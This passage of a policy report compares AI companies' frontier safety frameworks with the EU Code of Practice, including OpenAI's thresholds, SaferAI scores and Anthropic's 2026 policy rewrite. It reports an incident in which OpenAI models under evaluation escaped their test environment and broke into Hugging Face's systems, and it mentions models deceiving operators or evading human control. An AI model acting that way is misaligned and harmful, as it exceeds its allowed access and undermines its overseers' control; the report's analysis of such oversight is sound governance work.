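- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come to them;
- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights;
- decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and develop or deploy no such model "at all" if safeguards cannot bring the risk down;
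- keep improving these methods, and give named roles and enough resources to the work;
- tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

The promise to stop is firm, but much of the rest leaves companies discretion. They should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They can withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share these details with "trusted actors", of which the text names only home governments and the bodies those governments appoint. For OpenAI or Google, that means the US government. The commitments give the EU no particular role, whereas the Code makes the AI Office the main recipient of the same kind of information.

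The companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they announce the change and give reasons. No one is responsible for checking whether they comply, and there is no penalty if they don't.

Some supporters expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the group that wrote the Code's safety chapter, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, thought the commitments helped lay the foundation for national regulation.

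### How a framework works

METR (2025) looked for several elements in each company's framework, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on the deployed model, and conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from December 2023, has all four.

It deals only with harm on a very large scale, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable and severe, was not possible with the tools of 2021, and would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria, each with two thresholds:

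| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human help |
| Cybersecurity | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of significant software flaws | It finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
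| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | It works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and OpenAI must protect it against theft while developing it. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had not worked out those safeguards when it wrote the framework, so it promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had.

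Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model and must find out whether it has reached the High threshold in biology. It first runs automated tests that cover the stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past refusals. They decide in advance what score would suggest the model has reached the threshold, and treat any result as a lower bound because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

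The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. It can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. The group judges all the evidence together, so a high score alone does not mean the model has reached High. If the group decides that it has, staff must list the ways the model could cause severe harm and show how well the safeguards block each one. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a committee of the board.

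OpenAI's framework is specific about who decides and on what evidence, but much less specific about how much risk may remain. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI gives no figure for that. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the planned safeguards against misuse "fine directions" but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. It also called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high.

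Pistillo reported a similar complaint about the first version, that readers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon meant. The second version is more specific because it names a user (a novice) and a baseline (the tools of 2021), though people can still disagree about what "meaningful" means.

Pistillo proposed breaking each dangerous capability into the smaller skills a model would need first. International standards bodies would agree on the list, and every company would test for the same skills. Outsiders could then compare companies, and the tests would give earlier warning than a single threshold at the end. The approach would require broad agreement among experts on what those skills are, and Pistillo suggested that an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, begin the work.

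Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025, uses the same mechanism under other names. Its thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets the alert score for its early-warning tests below that level to give itself time to prepare. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The third version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

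*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies and found that only Google DeepMind addressed all four risk areas it looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's framework also considers whether a model could reason its way around human control. But the paper found the company's promises less firm than some others, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

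### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

The comparison by Stelling and colleagues for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, is the most detailed assessment of what the frameworks commit companies to do. The researchers adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

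Each company receives a score on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The criteria have different weights, but they fall into four groups that count equally, so the overall score is the average of the four group scores. Anthropic's is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%.

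| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
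| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve companies on every criterion, which would give it three times the median score. Most companies could therefore strengthen their frameworks considerably by adopting promises that a competitor has already made in writing. The gap between ordinary and best practice is widest in governance, where companies can borrow methods from other industries. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company scores only 39%, probably because some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

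Nearly all the frameworks share some weaknesses. Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of risk not already on its list. Every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. For loss of control, companies mostly describe research they hope to do instead of safeguards they have. Seven of the twelve score zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic describes in detail a senior executive responsible for risk. Under the Code, signatories are expected to have both functions or something equivalent, so many of these frameworks would need additions before they could serve as the document sent to the AI Office.

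Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies for their own planning than to outsiders trying to hold the companies to account. They also found that some revisions weakened earlier promises without a clear justification. Without an explanation, readers cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

The scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful developer with a short policy would score badly and a careless one could earn points for promises it does not keep. The method also gives credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is low enough to be useful. The standards come from industries that have had decades to develop them, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that the company does a third of what is needed to be safe.

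The ranking depends on the method too. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind, mainly because Meta makes more explicit commitments to work out how harm could occur and to monitor models after release. But AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped G42, the United Arab Emirates company ranked third, write its framework.

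Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The other scores also predate the incidents and policy changes of summer 2026.

### Which promises the companies kept

The deadline is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. METR counted nine new frameworks by March 2025 and noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents.

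Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had still not published a framework at the time of their study: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These six broke their promise outright. The other fourteen of the twenty signatories are the twelve companies the study scored and two that METR mentions.

Four of those six were among the original sixteen. According to the UK government, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said in Seoul that his company looked forward to discussing its framework at the Paris summit. Most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft two months earlier, which may explain why no framework followed. A smaller developer could also argue that it has no frontier models, because the commitments define these as models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. But the promise to publish a framework by the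 Paris summit has no exception for companies that have fallen behind.

xAI published a framework and then weakened it. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. In July, between the two versions, xAI had released Grok 4, a model whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI also released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. It published a card the following month.

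The best-known dispute over the Seoul promises concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April, but critics said the card had too little detail to show whether Google had followed its own framework. Google released a longer technical report in June.

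In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks, some by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

In the commitments, Google promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how it did so. It did not promise to publish the results on the day of release, and the text does not address "experimental" versions. Google's defence is therefore plausible on a literal reading, but it is weaker given the purpose of the promise, because for three weeks people could use the model without being able to find out what the tests had shown.

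Google would be less able to delay reporting under the Code, because a signatory must give the AI Office at least an interim Model Report by the time a model is on the market, even if the model is free. The public could still have to wait for a summary.

#### OpenAI's Critical threshold in 2026

OpenAI's framework faced a more serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An expert told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The models had worked on their own over a weekend, trying different forms of attack and combining several previously unknown software flaws.

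OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and said that a review was under way. The definition can be read in different ways. One version requires unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many" critical systems, so a single break-in, however skilful, might not meet it. The other requires a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, with only a general goal to work from. The expert's description fits this second version more closely.

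In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a different model, Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September, after further tests, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. OpenAI had never placed a model there before.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should have updated its policy by then. It had expected to do so before any model became Critical, and had promised to halt development until it had specified the necessary safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, describes a partial halt. The company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was on hold, and many other tasks involving Astra had to wait until they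 met new security rules. Some training and testing of Astra that already met the rules continued. OpenAI still planned to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was writing the revision.

OpenAI can argue that the new security rules were the safeguards it had promised to specify, and that work under them could therefore continue. Outsiders cannot test this argument, because the 2025 framework contains no standard for Critical models against which to compare the rules. OpenAI reported that the pauses and safeguards delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring alone needed about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. But it attributed the delays to the Hugging Face break-in as well as to Astra's capabilities, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the framework caused.

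The number of people at OpenAI who work on the framework is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

By the autumn OpenAI had added checks at earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI now also uses safety cases, trains its frontier models without live internet access, and monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools. These measures respond directly to the July incident, in which the harm came from a model that was still being tested and that no customer had used.

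### The Code and the company frameworks compared

The table compares the Code, and the parts of the Act that enforce it, with the company frameworks. Where the frameworks differ, it mainly uses OpenAI's.

| | The Code and the Act | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Four compulsory risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation), plus any others the company identifies | The company's choice. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement; Google DeepMind also covers manipulation |
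| Who sets the thresholds | The company, which must define measurable tiers for each of the four risks | The company. The Seoul text calls for input from trusted actors |
| Stopping conditions | No further development, sale or use unless the company finds the risks acceptable | OpenAI: no release at High without adequate safeguards; no further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards |
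| External evaluation | Compulsory before release, with two exceptions | OpenAI: if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available |
| Security | At least strong enough to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals | OpenAI: its own "High" standard for models that reach High |
| Internal use | Risk assessment includes development, but the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market | OpenAI: covers important agents that only employees use, and requires safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model at High for cybersecurity |
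| Incident reporting | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days | No fixed duty to report to a regulator |
| Publication | Framework and Model Reports go to the AI Office; public summaries only where necessary | Framework public in full; OpenAI also publishes test results for major releases, with redactions |
| Consequences of a breach | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover if the company has also breached the Act | Internal correction and bad publicity, unless a law such as California's penalises a company for breaking its own framework |

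The main advantage of the companies' frameworks is that anyone can read their thresholds. The expert who spoke to Fortune could argue that OpenAI had crossed a threshold because OpenAI had published it. A company that relied only on the Code could define its tiers in a document that only it and the AI Office saw. The public could then learn of a break-in without knowing whether the company had promised to stop work after one.

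The company thresholds are also more specific than anything in the Code. OpenAI, for example, describes how fast AI progress would have to become for the company to treat a model as Critical for self-improvement. The Code lets each company set its own limits, so most of the substance of a signatory's policy still has to come from work like OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's.

The Code leaves fewer decisions to the company. A signatory cannot leave manipulation off its list of risks, and it cannot skip external evaluation merely because it sees no need. Someone outside the company also receives the evidence before or soon after release. In the Gemini dispute, British parliamentarians could ask Google whether it had kept its commitments, but they could not force it to show them the test results. The Commission can demand documents and fine a company that refuses.

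Neither approach covers models still in development very reliably. OpenAI's framework applied to agents used only by its own staff, but models under evaluation still escaped their test environment. The Code's stopping rule extends to development, but the Act it rests on exempts research and testing before release. A company could argue that an experimental model it never intends to sell in Europe falls outside both the Code and the Act.

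### How the Code changed OpenAI's published policy

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is unusually clear evidence of EU influence, because the company changed its position twice in about a year. The first version of its framework tracked persuasion as a risk. The second, in April 2025, dropped it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said these harms did not meet its definition of severe harm, and it planned to address them through rules on political use of its products and investigations of misuse.

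Three months later, the final Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework alongside the first, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. This *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework OpenAI gives the AI Office, and also serves as the framework California's law requires. Manipulation is one of its four risk categories.

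The document draws recognisably on both laws. Its loss-of-control category includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which is wording from the Californian law. That law does not list manipulation among its catastrophic risks, so the document's manipulation category almost certainly comes from the Code. OpenAI had earlier removed manipulation on principle, but restored it in this document, which it wrote for regulators. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, but it had already been studying the subject for some time, so the timing is only weak evidence that the Code prompted the change.

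However, OpenAI added little. The Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, but the public summary contains none. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better against influence campaigns than testing before release. The unredacted version for the AI Office may contain more. For weapons and cyberattacks, the two upper tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds of OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek the views of independent experts, but the Code requires signatories to use external evaluators unless an exception applies.

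In other respects, the new framework is stricter than the Preparedness Framework. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths. It also sets out how OpenAI decides whether to report an incident to the authorities, which the Preparedness Framework does not cover.

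OpenAI applies the four risk categories to its most advanced models wherever their users are, so the manipulation assessment that the Code prompted also covers models Americans use. But it limits the duty to update Model Reports to models "subject to the EU AI Act" and makes an Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, in addition to the policy it had written for itself.

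## Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite: what happens when a company changes its own rule

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release a more capable model if it could not make the model safe enough. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that promise with one that depends largely on what its competitors do. Anthropic did not need permission from anyone outside the company to make the change, even though it had signed the EU's Code of Practice in summer 2025.

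### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

The original policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" Anthropic had measures that kept the risks acceptable.

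A footnote to the promise let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same capability without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk anyway. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic had adjusted the rules before. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers those safeguards had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's refusals. Two months later the final Code included insiders among the attackers signatories must guard against, so a signatory would now find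 that change harder to defend.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The difference is largest for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not steal them or misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work, and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The company says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

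An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
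- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it will not necessarily delay.

In version 3.0, a model was "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model that could help build a biological weapon but could not speed up AI research that much would not trigger either delay. However, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against such weapons whatever its rivals do.

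The appendix does not require a delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them has weak safeguards. That may be the usual situation. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart.

Two new kinds of document now do some of what the old rule did. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists targets for security, safeguards and alignment (making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend). Anthropic says these are goals on which it will publicly grade itself, "not hard commitments". One target was for Anthropic to become, by January 2027, at least as good as the participants in its bug-bounty programmes at finding ways around its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier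 Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this target in October 2026.

Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all of its public models and some internal ones, and in them the company must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions.

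Outsiders therefore learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than they did under the old policy, but have fewer fixed promises to judge its conduct by.

Anthropic revised the text four more times by July 2026. The first revision, in April, made clear that the company may also pause in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it creates no duty. Another revision strengthened oversight by letting the Trust request outside reviews and veto the choice of reviewers. The July revision (version 3.4) narrowed access to the full Risk Reports, which now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

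### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It writes that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

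Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that any company could meet the higher safety levels alone. The research organisation RAND had said that a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

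The thresholds had also proved less clear than Anthropic had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory study, but its results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

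The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). That objection holds even if the new policy is wiser than the old one. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and someone who chose to work for Anthropic or support it because of the promise cannot easily undo that choice.

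In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. As evidence that Anthropic still makes sacrifices for safety, he pointed out that it had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June while it built stronger protections against cyberattacks.

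The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold a model back when no rule requires it. Version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks, so its text did not require the delay. But this also means Anthropic could have released the models in February without breaking its policy.

In November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold requires that AI be a substantial cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress and that the acceleration seem likely to continue. Anthropic's August Risk Report had put the acceleration so far at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the evaluator METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already met the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned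 against that view. An estimate this close to 2 supports Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are hard to apply.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner notes that the public cannot check the determination because Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts.

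Under the appendix, the determination would require a pause only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that it was well ahead, or strong evidence that all its close competitors were careful. On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless announced that it was postponing the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports that Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to an incident. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the announcement more broadly, as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

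### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had addressed the same problem in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements for that capability. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

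OpenAI's framework requires the safeguards unless the company can justify an exception, while Anthropic's appendix requires a delay only if the company has evidence about its competitors. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so that evidence may be unclear. In that case, OpenAI must still apply the full safeguards, but Anthropic does not have to delay.

OpenAI's exception could still permit a large reduction in its safeguards. They could be stronger than a reckless competitor's and still be weak, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

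The table shows how each rule applies when a company's new model is dangerous, its safeguards are not ready, and a competitor has already released a similar model with weak safeguards.

| Rule | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Stop, unless it uses the footnote to lower its requirements |
| Anthropic's policy since version 3.0 | No duty to delay. If it relies on the comparison, it must explain it in a Risk Report and get approval from the board and the Trust |
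| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Wait for the required safeguards, or lower the requirement under the conditions above |
| The EU Code | Stop unless it finds the risk acceptable. The Code has no exception for what competitors do |

### What the Code requires when a framework changes

A signatory can rewrite its framework at any time without the AI Office's consent. It must send the AI Office the unredacted new version, with a changelog giving its reasons, within five business days after approving it.

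This duty might not have applied to Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it writes for regulators, and covers EU and California requirements in its Frontier Compliance Framework. The Code's rules on changes apply to the framework a company adopts under the Code. If the compliance framework did not rely on the promise to pause, Anthropic could drop the promise without filing a change with the EU. Calvin considers the compliance framework weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally.

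The Code does limit what a signatory can write in the framework it files. The *Safety and Security Chapter* requires signatories' frameworks to ensure that "the systemic risks stemming from their models are acceptable", and a signatory may not go ahead with a model that fails this test. A company could not satisfy the Code with a rule that it will contain unacceptable risks only while it is ahead of its competitors, even if it recorded that rule in a changelog.

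A company's framework must also remain at least state of the art, and a competitor's poor safeguards do not lower that standard. Under one of the Code's recitals, a company may use a less advanced method only if that method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk (*Safety and Security Chapter*).

### Whether competitors' risks can count

The Code does not say how a company should treat risks that already exist because of someone else's model. Suppose a competitor has released a model that anyone can download and that gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. A signatory with an equally capable model could argue that the risk from its own release is acceptable because the release adds almost nothing to the existing danger. This is different from arguing that it may take an unacceptable risk because its competitor did.

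Some of the Code's wording helps this argument. In two places, the Code already reduces a company's duties because of other models. A company can skip external evaluation for a model that is similar in safety to a suitable reference model, and it does not need to protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already available for download. The Code's description of weapons risk also depends partly on whether a model makes an attack easier, which requires a comparison with the help already available to attackers.

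But both of those exceptions concern testing and security, and the drafters wrote no similar exception into the rule on acceptable risk. The argument is also weak for loss of control. If a competitor's model might deceive its operators, a second model that might do the same adds another source of danger. And if every company were allowed to count only the risk it added, all of them could go ahead while the total risk became intolerable. Anthropic's policy does require its Risk Reports to acknowledge significant absolute risks, even where the company considers its own contribution small.

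By early December 2026, no regulator or court had publicly decided whether such an argument is valid under the Code, how much risk is "acceptable", or whether weakening a framework can breach Article 55 even before the company releases a model under the weaker rules. Signatories could discuss these questions in a taskforce that the European Commission has set out. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which aims to make signatories apply the Code consistently, but its views would not bind a court.

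### What the AI Office could do about a weaker framework

Anthropic rewrote its policy more than five months before the Commission could use its enforcement powers. According to the Future of Life Institute, these include demanding information, inspecting models and ordering recalls.

If a signatory weakened its framework today, the AI Office could start by comparing the new version with the old one and asking the company why it made the changes. The Commission could then formally request information and fine the company for misleading answers. If the answers were not enough to judge whether the company was complying, the Commission could evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.

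Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can then ask the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers during that dialogue to take particular measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. This is the Act's most direct answer to withdrawn promises, because a company could not undo such a commitment by publishing a new version of its policy. But the Commission can make only the measures the company offers binding, and only once it has opened a case.

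The Commission would find it harder to fine a company simply for promising less than before. It would have to show that the company had breached the Act, for example because its remaining safeguards did not adequately reduce the systemic risk. The company's earlier policy could help prove this. If Anthropic once treated a safeguard as necessary, the Commission could ask what evidence had changed. It could also cite the industry recommendations in version 3.0, which set out what Anthropic thinks would keep catastrophic risk low.

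### Flexible promises and binding rules

That last possibility gives companies a reason to keep their published ambitions vague or leave them out, since a regulator could use those ambitions against them. On this view, voluntary policies can be more demanding than legal ones because a company can revise them if they turn out to be mistaken or impossible.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why quick revision can be useful. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress constant, because the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The first correction came about five weeks after version 3.0 took effect, and the second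 about three months later. The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP was still in force in July 2026, more than a year after governments and researchers had begun asking the Commission to revise it.

The evidence that legal duties discourage ambitious promises is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote separate documents for regulators, and OpenAI's public summary contains little about manipulation, the risk the company had dropped from its own policy. Companies trying to limit their legal exposure would be expected to act this way. But Anthropic gives a more ordinary reason for keeping the documents separate. It wants its main policy to focus on the most extreme risks, while laws such as California's define catastrophic risk with their own numerical thresholds.

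Anthropic cited uncertain evidence, the difficulty of acting alone and the lack of government action as its reasons for giving up its promise to pause. Legal liability did not cause the change. In version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that the best solution would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments were adequate. According to Mathur, Amodei went further in November 2026 and called for laws that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model if the risks were unacceptable.

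So Anthropic's main argument for flexibility is that it should not bind itself while its competitors remain free. A rule that applied to all of them would answer much of that argument. The Code is only partly such a rule, because it lets each company judge what risk is acceptable and some developers have not signed its safety chapter. Article 55 binds those developers too, but a company can promise more than the article requires in a separate policy and later withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did.

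## Signing, partly signing and refusing the Code: Mistral, xAI, Meta and Chinese developers

Most leading Western developers of frontier models have signed the EU's Code of Practice. Meta refused all of it, xAI accepted one of its three chapters, and no Chinese developer has signed. The Act imposes the same duties on companies whether or not they sign, so comparing signatories with non-signatories gives some idea of how much difference the Code itself has made.

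### Who has signed

The Commission announced about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, as Kroet reported. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named 21 companies that had signed all three chapters:

- large technology companies and frontier developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI;
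- smaller or more specialised companies: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

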